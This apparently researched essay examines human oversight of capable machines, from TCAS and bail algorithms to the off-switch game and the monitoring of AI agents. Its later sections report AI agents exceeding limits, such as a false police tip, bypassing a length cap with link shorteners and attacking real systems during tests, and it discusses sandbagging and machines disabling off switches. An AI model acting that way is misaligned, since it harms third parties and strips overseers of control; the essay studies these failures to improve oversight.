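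People can safely rely on a proof that is far beyond their understanding, because a checker can verify it without the author's cooperation. By contrast, anyone can read a model's written reasoning, but they can't be sure that it is complete.

### What survives a gap in knowledge

The safest evidence to show people who know less than the machine is evidence they can check without being skilled at the task or trusting the machine. A formal proof comes close, once a competent person has read the theorem. A log of actions also comes close if a separate system records it and people use it to answer simple questions, such as whether an agent contacted an outside server. The log is less useful when people have to understand what an action means to see the harm, as with a harmful line of code that looks harmless.

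A gauge can meet the same standard. The crew of the icy aircraft didn't need to fly better than the automation to understand a needle showing that it had used nine-tenths of its available control. This kind of observability, which shows how close a machine is to its limits, stays useful however skilled the machine is, provided the designers know which limit to measure.

Genuine quotations offer weaker protection because the machine selects them, though a second search by someone else can partly make up for that. Debate may eventually rank with quotations if it reliably leads judges to points they can check. Written reasoning is worth keeping because it can help catch a machine that isn't hiding anything, but finding no problems in it is only weak reassurance. Explanations that come with a verdict are the weakest protection, since they raise people's confidence in wrong answers as well as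 right ones.

Much professional work has some parts that a client can check and others that they can't. A client can check the sums and look up the citations in a consultant's report without being able to judge its forecasts. An organisation can ask for more of the work in a form that people or simple programs can check, and test a sample of the rest. This takes extra effort, as Bainbridge expected, but the effort was fairly modest for the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and that formalising and verifying it took another 17.

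## Should people keep the power to overrule a machine that is usually right?

Under the principle of directability, a person who has checked a machine's answer and disagrees with it could overrule the machine. But the better the machine is, the more often the person will be the one who is wrong. In aviation, where much of the thinking about team players began, the rules now forbid crews to overrule a machine in at least one situation.

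### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and issues a "resolution advisory", an order to climb or descend, if a collision threatens. The two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

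*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend with 43 seconds left. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. A copilot in the Tupolev, who had no duties on that flight, pointed out the instruction to climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who knew nothing of the advisories, repeated his order. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

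Simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed at a safe vertical distance if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. The BFU also concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted.

The accident was a failure of coordination as well as of human judgement. TCAS works only if each crew can count on the other to obey it, much as traffic depends on everyone driving on the same side of the road. By disobeying, the Tupolev's crew broke what Klein and colleagues call mutual predictability, and disobeying would have broken it even if they had been excellent judges of a collision.

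TCAS also handled the disagreement badly. As both aircraft descended, it told the Boeing to descend faster and later told the Tupolev to climb faster. The software could reverse its advisories, but only under conditions that this encounter didn't meet. Before the accident, engineers had developed a modification that would have produced a reversal, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the new advisory.

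The Tupolev's crew had some reason to follow the controller. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and international procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement". However, training objectives from 1997 said that pilots should follow an advisory over a conflicting instruction, and ICAO (2002), the United Nations aviation agency, repeated those objectives in a letter to its member states. BFU found the rules incomplete and partly contradictory. Eurocontrol's *Follow the RA!* (2002) describes a Boeing 737 pilot who also followed the controller. The pilot received an advisory to climb but kept descending as the controller had asked, and crossed another airliner's path at a distance of less than one nautical mile.

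Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS advisories whatever a controller tells them. ICAO later put this into its operating procedures, and UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* contains much the same rule. Pilots must respond at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. ICAO also forbids them to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Automated warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground take precedence over TCAS.

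The BFU accepted that in principle the pilot should have the final decision, but held that in these few seconds the pilot has no better basis for deciding than TCAS does. That argument goes beyond the need for coordination and is much the same as Bainbridge's argument about plant operators.

### What pilots do with the rule

Crews still fail to follow many advisories. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, report a study of nine million flight hours in which crews followed only 38% of advisories. In 58% of cases they did not follow the advisory or flew the opposite way. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, puts opposite manoeuvres alone at 34%.

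FlightGlobal reports that about half of the pilots who received a TCAS instruction to climb or descend failed to reach the required rate. Some of them may only have been slow or gentle with the controls, rather than deliberately overriding the system. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, although crews still flew almost a third of the advisories incorrectly. Eurocontrol, which carried out the study, says it can't show directly whether safety suffered.

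One remedy is to leave less of the manoeuvre to the crew. Airbus offers one function that uses the autopilot and flight director to help pilots fly an advisory correctly and another that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace.

### A machine that takes the controls

Fighter aircraft have gone further with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the National Academies review mentioned as a case of a machine taking over from a person. The system combines satellite positioning with a digital terrain map. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, it scans the ground around the aircraft's current and projected position and begins an automatic recovery at the last instant.

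Auto GCAS is most useful when the pilot can't respond at all. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness under high acceleration in an F-16, when no advisory could have helped him. The system flew the aircraft away from the ground, and he survived.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. For scale, DefenceTalk reports that the US Air Force had 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which an F-16 flew into the ground, with 24 deaths.

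The laboratory says that such crashes cause 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of them. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. But the laboratory helped develop the system, and a count of saves leaves out unnecessary recoveries.

The pilot gives up very little control in return. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, says the system should activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground. The pilot therefore flies until there is almost no other way to save the aircraft, and regains control afterwards. A conscious pilot can also cancel the recovery with a switch on the stick.

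Both aviation systems operate in situations where the case for human overrides is unusually weak. Pilots have hardly any time to think, and the machine has most of the relevant information. A pilot may have good reasons for flying low that the software doesn't take into account, but nobody disputes the goal of avoiding a crash.

### Judges and a risk algorithm

Judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial have more time than pilots and may learn things in court that no database contains, so they ought to make better use of an override. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in which judges could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. The decisions came from one US city and begin in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, NBER's summary of the working paper.

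Such a study has to deal with missing outcomes. The court finds out whether a defendant keeps to the terms of release only if the judge releases them. So a judge who wrongly overrules an algorithm to jail someone never sees the mistake, and neither does a researcher who only compares the records. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to estimate accuracy despite the missing outcomes.

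In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The average therefore combines two different groups, and a court that abolished overrides would lose the good overrides along with the bad. It might prefer to leave the power with the judges who use it well, but it would first have to identify them. Suppose 100 judges each make 50 overrides, and every override has an even chance of being right. About ten judges would still get 30 or more right by luck. The court would have to test the apparent experts on new cases, and some of the outcomes it needs for that test are missing.

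Judges may also follow or overrule an algorithm for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. The results fit the idea that a recommendation protects judges from blame when a defendant later causes trouble, but only if they followed it. If that is right, an organisation can let its staff overrule a machine and still make them afraid to do so.

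### When an override pays

Reviewers who improve a weak machine's results can make a strong machine's results worse. Suppose a machine decides 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong. Reviewers correct 40% of its errors but wrongly reverse 1% of its correct answers. They fix 80 errors and create 98 new ones, so the total rises from 200 to 218. At these rates, review reduces the total only if the machine is wrong in more than about 2.4% of cases.

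The reviewers in this example are fairly good, since they are 40 times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. But the machine gives 49 times as many right answers as wrong ones, so the reviewers still introduce more errors than they correct.

Fixing an error may be worth more than avoiding a new one, though. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that people catch and r the share of its correct answers that they wrongly reverse. If K is the average cost of the errors they catch, divided by the average cost of the errors they create, the override pays when

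K > r(1 − e) / (c × e)

The table keeps the same reviewers and changes only the machine.

| Machine's error rate | Errors fixed | Errors created | How much costlier the fixed errors must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 95 | Can be half as costly |
| 2% | 80 | 98 | 1.2 times |
| 0.5% | 20 | About 100 | 5 times |
| 0.1% | 4 | About 100 | 25 times |

If all errors are equally harmful, these reviewers stop being useful once the machine's error rate falls below about 2.4%. The table also favors the reviewers, because it holds their catch rate at 40% as the machine improves and leaves out the cost of their time.

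Many jobs can easily meet a requirement of five to one. If a bank clerk wrongly holds up a payment, the customer waits an hour, while a fraud that gets through may cost thousands. But K depends on the errors people catch. A machine may make a few disastrous mistakes, but if reviewers mostly catch its spelling errors, the disasters they miss don't count toward K.

With TCAS, a wrong order and a wrong refusal are about equally harmful, since either can end in a collision. Letting pilots overrule it would therefore improve safety only if they fixed more errors than they created, and the rule that they must follow its orders reflects a judgement that they wouldn't.

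An organisation can also change how often reviewers catch errors and wrongly reverse decisions by limiting when they may step in, for example by requiring them to name a specific fact that the machine lacked or got wrong. Suppose this halves the share of errors they catch, to 20%, but cuts wrongful reversals from 1% to 0.1%. At a machine error rate of 0.5%, they would fix ten errors and create about ten in every 10,000 decisions. For review to be worthwhile, the fixed errors would only have to be about as serious as the new ones, instead of five times as serious.

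### Skill at the wrong goal

These calculations assume that everyone agrees on what counts as an error. A route planner may be very good at minimising fuel and still choose the wrong routes for passengers who would gladly pay for a smoother flight. Its record would look excellent, because the record measures how well it meets the goal it was given. A more skilled planner won't correct this, and may make it worse by finding rougher routes that save a little more fuel.

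People might then want to switch the machine off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent them, even without a fear of death, because it can't finish the job once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a rational machine would leave its off switch enabled.

In their game, a robot can take an action on behalf of a human. Its objective is to do what is good for her, but it has incomplete information about what that is. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or tell her the planned action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

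If the person always chooses correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. She will stop the action only if it is bad for her, in which case stopping it also serves the robot's objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad for her, because her decision provides information about what she wants.

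Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. Waiting for a human who never errs is worth 7, because she allows all the good actions and stops all the bad ones.

Now suppose she chooses wrongly with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. She saves an average of 6(1 − q) by stopping bad actions and loses an average of 7q by stopping good ones. The saving exceeds the loss when q is below 6/13, or about 46%. The robot should therefore ask her before acting even if she is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

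If the robot is 97% sure that the action is good, waiting for the human's decision prevents much less harm on average. Waiting is then worthwhile only if she errs less than about 6% of the time.

| | Robot 70% sure | Robot 97% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1.0 | 9.1 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| Wait for a human who errs 20% of the time | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| Human error rate at which waiting stops paying | 46% | 6% |

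Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve:

incentive to wait = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance of its uncertainty about that value. S is the average rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value. C is the probability that she goes against the robot's best guess. If she pressed the switch at random, S would be zero, and waiting could only lose value. If the robot has almost no uncertainty, the first term nearly vanishes, and any realistic rate of human error is enough to make it act alone.

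*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, so the problem isn't limited to normal distributions.

### Why the machine shouldn't do this sum

The robot makes the same calculation that an organisation makes about its reviewers, weighing the harm people prevent against the good decisions they spoil. But when the robot does the calculation, people keep the power to stop it only while it estimates that their interventions do more good than harm.

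Those estimates may be wrong exactly when people need the switch. Suppose the robot is 97% sure of its action but should be only 70% sure, and the human errs 20% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.1 and waiting 7.6, so it acts. The true values are 1.0 and 4.4. By following the rule correctly, the robot loses more than three-quarters of the value it would have gained by waiting.

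A more competent machine may be more likely to act alone, because its confidence will usually be justified and it will have observed many human mistakes. Acting alone would be the right choice most of the time, which makes the exceptions harder to notice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves warn that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct". They also don't think every human should have an off switch. In their example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, and it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off button. But a very capable machine could come to decide that all of us are as unfit to overrule it as the toddler, and in the off-switch game it would have no reason to stop if it were mistaken.

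Designers might try to make the machine less certain about what the human wants, but beyond a certain point this reduces the value of its work, and the loss grows as the machine has more actions to choose from. A less certain machine might also still bypass the human. In the game, her decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, use that source to learn what she wants, and then decide for itself.

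Building uncertainty about human goals into a machine is useful because it gives the machine a reason to ask. But that reason weakens as the machine's confidence grows, so uncertainty is a poor foundation for directability. The externally enforced "policies" that Klein and colleagues proposed are sounder in this respect, because they don't depend on the agent judging human input to be useful. The enforcing mechanism needs strong protection, though, if the agent is capable enough to look for ways around it.

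### Overruling, halting and redirecting

Directability lets a person correct a machine's decision, give it new facts and goals, or stop it altogether. Each of these powers requires different knowledge, and the case against overrides mostly concerns only one of them.

| Power | What the person needs to know | What a mistake usually costs |
|---|---|---|
| Overruling one decision | That this answer is wrong and theirs is better | One more wrong answer |
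| Halting the system | That something has gone wrong, and that stopping is safe | The work lost while it is stopped |
| Redirecting the system | What people want, or a fact that the machine lacks | Good work towards the wrong end |

People who do harm when they override individual decisions can still be good at knowing when to halt the machine. Suppose the reviewers from the earlier example check a machine with an error rate of 0.5%. In a sample of 1,000 decisions, they would object to about 12 and be right about only two, so acting on all 12 objections would be a mistake.

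If a faulty update raised the machine's error rate to 10%, the same reviewers would object to about 49 decisions in 1,000, up from 12. An increase that large would almost never happen by chance, so their manager would have good reason to stop the machine and investigate, even without knowing which objections were right. Weak judges can still help decide when to halt the machine because that decision relies on a pattern across many cases, which no single case would show.

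This works only for failures that people can at least partly see. If the machine pursued a wrong goal while its answers still looked normal, the count would stay at 12. The manager would need some other reason to stop it, such as a record of actions it had no permission to take.

Halting also requires a safe state to stop in. The off-switch game includes one by giving "off" a value of zero. The crews over Überlingen had no safe state, since continuing level was also dangerous. A bank can usually pause a program that approves loans, although some customers will be annoyed. A hospital may not be able to pause one that controls a patient's breathing unless someone is ready to take over.

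People have kept more control over TCAS than the rule about following its advisories suggests. The UK CAA lets crews switch off the advisories when an abnormal procedure calls for it or the aircraft's performance is limited. Engineers can alter the logic, as they had begun to do before the accident, and regulators can change the rules for using it. Engineers and regulators have time to look at many encounters before making these changes, but a crew in the middle of one must normally obey the advisory.

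Bail could work in a similar way, although its goals are much more disputed. If judges' record is as poor as Angelova and colleagues found, a court might take the power to overrule the algorithm away from most of its judges. The court would still have to decide how many missed court dates justify keeping one more person in jail, and it can't work that out from the algorithm's accuracy.

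## Which safeguards still work when nobody can follow every decision?

A judge can hear each defendant before deciding whether to follow an algorithm's recommendation. Software agents that make hundreds of decisions a second are too fast for anyone to review each decision, so people have to supervise them in some other way.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). "Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale of automation, at which Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the highest level no person is involved, and Anthropic says Claude has not reached it in any area the company measured.

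In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month, or over 370 a second. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would have taken more than 17,000 people working full time.

People also struggle to keep up with the finished work. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the summer of 2026 as in 2024. A daily code review that once took ten minutes would now take seven and a half hours if people read as carefully as before.

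So Anthropic has software do most of the checking. One monitor looks at every action before an agent carries it out, and blocks about one in 47,000, which comes to at least 21,000 in August. Another reads the agents' transcripts afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of these go to people. (These are not the only cases people look at, since supervisors also see the results of the tasks they assign.)

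According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic compiled these figures itself, partly from Slack messages and other internal documents. They are decent evidence of scale but weak evidence of how well the supervision works. A block shows only that a monitor flagged something, and the number of blocks doesn't show how many harmful actions got through.

Companies test their monitors with invented transcripts of agents misbehaving. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* found that Anthropic had published how often its monitors flagged these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts passed the later filters and reached a person. If a monitor flagged 90% of them and the later filters discarded half of those, people would see only 45%. The later filters matter a great deal when only one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a person.

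Outsiders have begun to review Anthropic's AI development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding doesn't show whether the monitors catch what they should. Anthropic also redacted much of the review, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check.

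### What people can do instead

People who can't review every decision have at least five other ways to control a machine. Each requires some knowledge, but usually much less than doing the machine's job does.

| Safeguard | What the person must know | What the person need not know |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Which actions could do serious harm, and which ones the job requires | How the machine will do the job |
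| Testing before use | What conditions the machine will meet, and what counts as failure | How the machine gets its results |
| Review of samples | How to recognise a fault in the case being reviewed | What happened in all the other cases |
| Records for investigation | What harm to look into, and how to read the record | What the machine was doing at the time |
| Authority to halt | That something is seriously wrong, and that stopping is safe | Which decisions were wrong, or how to correct them |

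### Limits on what the machine may do

Klein and colleagues called such limits "policies" and wanted a mechanism outside the agent to enforce them. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes recent mishaps that show how much a limit's effectiveness depends on its wording and on who enforces it.

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions ruled out actions such as logging in or sharing personal information, but they didn't mention submitting forms. Anyone who writes a list of forbidden actions has to think of every action worth forbidding. A list of permitted actions is safer when incomplete, because anything left off it stays blocked, but the agent will also get stuck more often on harmless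 work.

In another test, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission of a form. The model submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. It apparently accounted for the limit but misjudged which step was final. A browser that couldn't submit forms would have prevented this mistake. Anthropic has since done something similar by extending its internet cutoff to all internal evaluations.

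Even an enforced limit can restrict the wrong thing. To block attacks and other unwanted actions, Anthropic caps the length of requests in some of the tools its models use to fetch web pages. Several models got around the cap with free link-shortening services. The cap controlled only the length of a link, but the danger came from what a long link might contain or do.

Large numbers of agents create another problem, because actions that are harmless individually can do damage together. One agent sending a website one request a second causes no trouble, but 30,000 agents doing so could overwhelm it. Somebody therefore has to limit the total number of requests as well as what each agent may do. Setting that limit requires knowing roughly how much traffic the website can handle, but not why the agents are sending the requests.

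### Testing before use

Testing a machine takes little skill at the machine's task. A poor chess player can find out which of two engines is stronger by having them play a thousand games and counting the wins. But the tester has to know what the machine will face in use, and the San Antonio flight showed that even designers looking for a program's weaknesses can miss an important one.

Tests can also cause harm if the people running them get a basic fact wrong. According to Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks*, Claude models reached real company systems during three cybersecurity evaluations. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business with the same name as a fictional company in the test and got into a working database. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems downloaded it.

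The evaluators could have prevented this without being better hackers than Claude, by making sure the test environment was cut off from the internet. Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to use sealed environments, try to break out of them beforehand, and monitor the models continuously.

A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it than afterwards. Or it may do badly on purpose, as GPT-6 Astra could when OpenAI's testers pushed it to. Tests are therefore better evidence of what a model can do when it tries than of what it will do later, so people have to keep checking some of its work once it is in use.

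### How many cases must people read?

If a machine makes a certain kind of fault in one case out of 1,000, people reviewing a random sample must read about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, even if they recognise every fault they see.

Let p be the chance that a case contains the fault, r the share of faults that reviewers recognise, and n the number of cases they read. The chance that they find at least one is

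1 − (1 − p × r)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × r)

For rare faults, n is very close to 3 / (p × r). If p is 0.001 and reviewers recognize every fault they see, they need to review about 3,000 cases.

Real reviewers miss some errors, so the table uses rates from Shi and colleagues' study for illustration. On questions Sonnet got wrong, participants were right 36.7% of the time without Sonnet's help and 20.6% with it. They were answering questions rather than inspecting an agent's work, so the rates for a real review could be quite different.

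| Share of faults recognised | Cases needed for a fault in 1 of 20 | Cases needed for a fault in 1 of 1,000 | Hours for the rarer fault, at five minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 60 | About 3,000 | 250 |
| 36.7% | About 160 | About 8,200 | 680 |
| 20.6% | About 290 | About 14,500 | 1,210 |

Sampling takes little time for common faults. Even the weakest reviewers in the table need only about three working days for a fault that occurs in one case out of 20. For the rarer fault, they need about 30 weeks of one person's time, and by then the developer may well have replaced the machine.

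Showing reviewers the machine's reasoning first would be a mistake here if it lowered their recognition rate as much as Sonnet's suggestions did, because they would have to check more than 6,000 extra cases. A more capable machine also requires a larger sample, because its faults are rarer. If the fault rate fell to one in 10,000, reviewers who still recognised 20.6% of faults would need about 145,000 cases instead of 14,500.

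These figures assume that the cases are independent, so finding no fault in one doesn't change the chance of a fault in the next. Agents that run on the same model, often on the same project, may well break this assumption. Suppose each transcript contains 100 actions, and in one transcript out of 1,000 every action is faulty, while the rest have no faults. The overall rate is still one faulty action in 1,000. Reviewers who read 3,000 actions chosen at random would still have a 95% chance of finding a fault, but if they read the same number of actions in 30 complete transcripts, their chance would be only 3%.

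The formula also assumes that reviewers have an independent 36.7% chance of recognizing the fault each time they see it, which may not be true. If they reliably notice some kinds of fault and never notice others, no sample is large enough to reveal the kinds they miss. Reading more cases helps when reviewers miss a fault through bad luck or inattention, but not when they lack the knowledge to recognize it.

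Reviewing a sample of decisions and finding nothing wrong also doesn't rule out rare faults. If reviewers who recognize every fault they see read 3,000 decisions and find none, they can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is faulty. For agents that make a billion decisions a month, that still allows up to a million faulty ones. A fault in one decision out of ten million would occur about 100 times a month, and people would have to read 30 million decisions to have a 95% chance of finding it. The same arithmetic applies to testing before use, so ruling out a rare disaster requires a limit that makes the disastrous action impossible.

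Anthropic's software picks the 50 weekly cases that look most serious, so they aren't a random sample. If the software is good, people will find far more faults this way than in 50 random transcripts. But the chosen cases can't show how often the software overlooks something. To learn that, people also have to read unflagged transcripts, and at 50 a week, reading 3,000 would take more than a year.

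The organisation must then find out how good its reviewers are. It could mix invented cases with known faults into the ordinary ones and count how many of the faulty cases the reviewers catch. Companies already test their monitors similarly, and following the invented cases all the way to a person would also close the gap that GovAI found.

### Records and the power to halt

Records let people investigate a decision that nobody watched. When Anthropic examined the transcript behind the false police tip, it concluded that Claude seemed to be producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. The police could hardly have worked this out from the form, which had no name or contact details.

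But somebody has to check what the machine has done. Claude sent the tip on 18 July, and according to the Philadelphia police, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The department called the delay unacceptable. The consequences were slight because the department had flagged the message as spam, but the same delay in discovering a false medical record or a wrong dose could be disastrous.

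Records therefore suit harm that people can undo or prevent from happening again. An organisation can also search them once it knows what to look for. Investigators who find one improper form, for example, can look for every other form the agents submitted, which is much easier than reading everything in the hope of noticing something odd. This works only if the agents can't edit the record and it covers their actions as well as what they wrote about them.

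Being able to halt the agents is valuable even to people who are poor judges of single decisions, as the faulty update showed. But at 370 decisions a second, the agents will make another 111,000 while a manager takes five minutes to decide whether to stop them.

Where stopping is safe, an organisation can have the machine pause automatically at a set warning sign, such as a sharp rise in blocked actions, and let a person decide whether to restart it. The person can take longer to decide because the situation isn't getting worse during the pause. Bainbridge wanted a similar automatic response for failures that develop within seconds.

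Anthropic's own halts were slower and more deliberate. After the cybersecurity incidents, it stopped outside testing for about a month and resumed after building new safeguards, including software that can block an attempted escape and alert a person. Testing is fairly easy to stop because few customers depend on it from hour to hour. A company may find it much harder to pause a service that earns its revenue, so the person with the power to halt it also needs protection from being punished for a false alarm.

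### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include systems for employment, education, migration, biometrics and access to essential services, as well as AI built into certain regulated products. The requirement would probably not cover Anthropic's research agents, because the Act does not list AI research as a high-risk use.

Article 14, as reproduced by INNOQ, requires developers to design such systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises what overseers should be able to do: understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and interrupt the system. *Article 14 human oversight* specifies that interruption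 must be possible through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state".

Most of the EU AI Act's oversight requirements describe what a human overseer must be able to do. The law doesn't generally require a person to read every decision, so an organisation could meet many of these requirements with sampled review and a reliable way to stop the system. For some biometric identification, though, two people must each verify a match before anyone acts on it. *EU AI Act human oversight* stresses that they must do so separately, so that one doesn't just countersign the other's opinion. Some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from this two-person check.

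Separate checks are a sound idea for the same reasons that independent answers were valuable in the experiments by Shi and colleagues. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of false matches would together miss only 4% if their mistakes were unrelated, but more if the same misleading likeness fooled them both.

The duty to be aware of automation bias is a weaker safeguard, because people can know about a bias and still have it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, also examines how unevenly the law divides responsibility for the problem between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. The provider may design a clear warning, but the deployer decides how much time a reviewer has for each case.

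None of this applies yet, because a law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the start. The law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

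### When oversight is only for show

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that duties like these can do harm. They rest on what he calls "an uninterrogated assumption", that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, a rule requiring a human overseer will make a bad algorithm look acceptable without making it safe. An agency that would otherwise have had to defend the system can then point to the overseer.

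Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) take up this argument in *Humanwashing* and give an example of the incentive. Some protections in the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation may escape those duties by adding a person to the process, even if that person hardly ever changes anything. Wilson and colleagues compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is.

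In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it, because the blame falls on the nearest person, who may have had little control over what happened.

One of her cases is the accident at Three Mile Island. The operators took much of the blame, although a control-room light had misled them. The light showed that the command to close a valve had been sent, but the valve was stuck open.

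The sampling figures show how easily this could happen to a reviewer. A reviewer who recognises only 20.6% of faults will approve about four out of five faulty cases. If one of those cases later leads to serious harm, the record will name the reviewer as the trained person who looked at the fault and passed it, even though the organisation could have predicted the failure when it set up the review.

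Both criticisms are strong against untested oversight. The best reply is that organisations can test it. They can plant known faults and measure how many the overseers catch, how many good decisions they spoil and how long they take to stop the system. They can then compare the results with those of the machine alone. A regulator could reasonably read the word "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring such evidence. Wilson and colleagues want organisations to ask similar questions, including what the person can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening makes any difference.

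Green is closer to this position than his criticism may suggest. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting one. He also proposes that the public should be able to review the case. Under such a rule, an agency could no longer use an ineffective overseer to excuse a flawed system. Only abolishing the oversight duty would leave the flawed system in place and might also remove the stop button.

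A fair response to Elish is to make people responsible for what they control. Managers choose the sample size, the time allowed for each case and the limits on the machine, so they should answer for faults those choices made likely. Reviewers should answer for reviewing carefully, but not for missing a fault that most careful reviewers would also miss.

The reply depends on regulators insisting on the tests. Article 14 sets no minimum share of faults that overseers must catch, and a company could satisfy a lenient regulator with a training course and a stop button. Planted faults also measure only how well people catch the kinds of fault the testers thought to plant. An overseer could do well on every test and still miss a new kind of failure in a machine that knows more than the testers.
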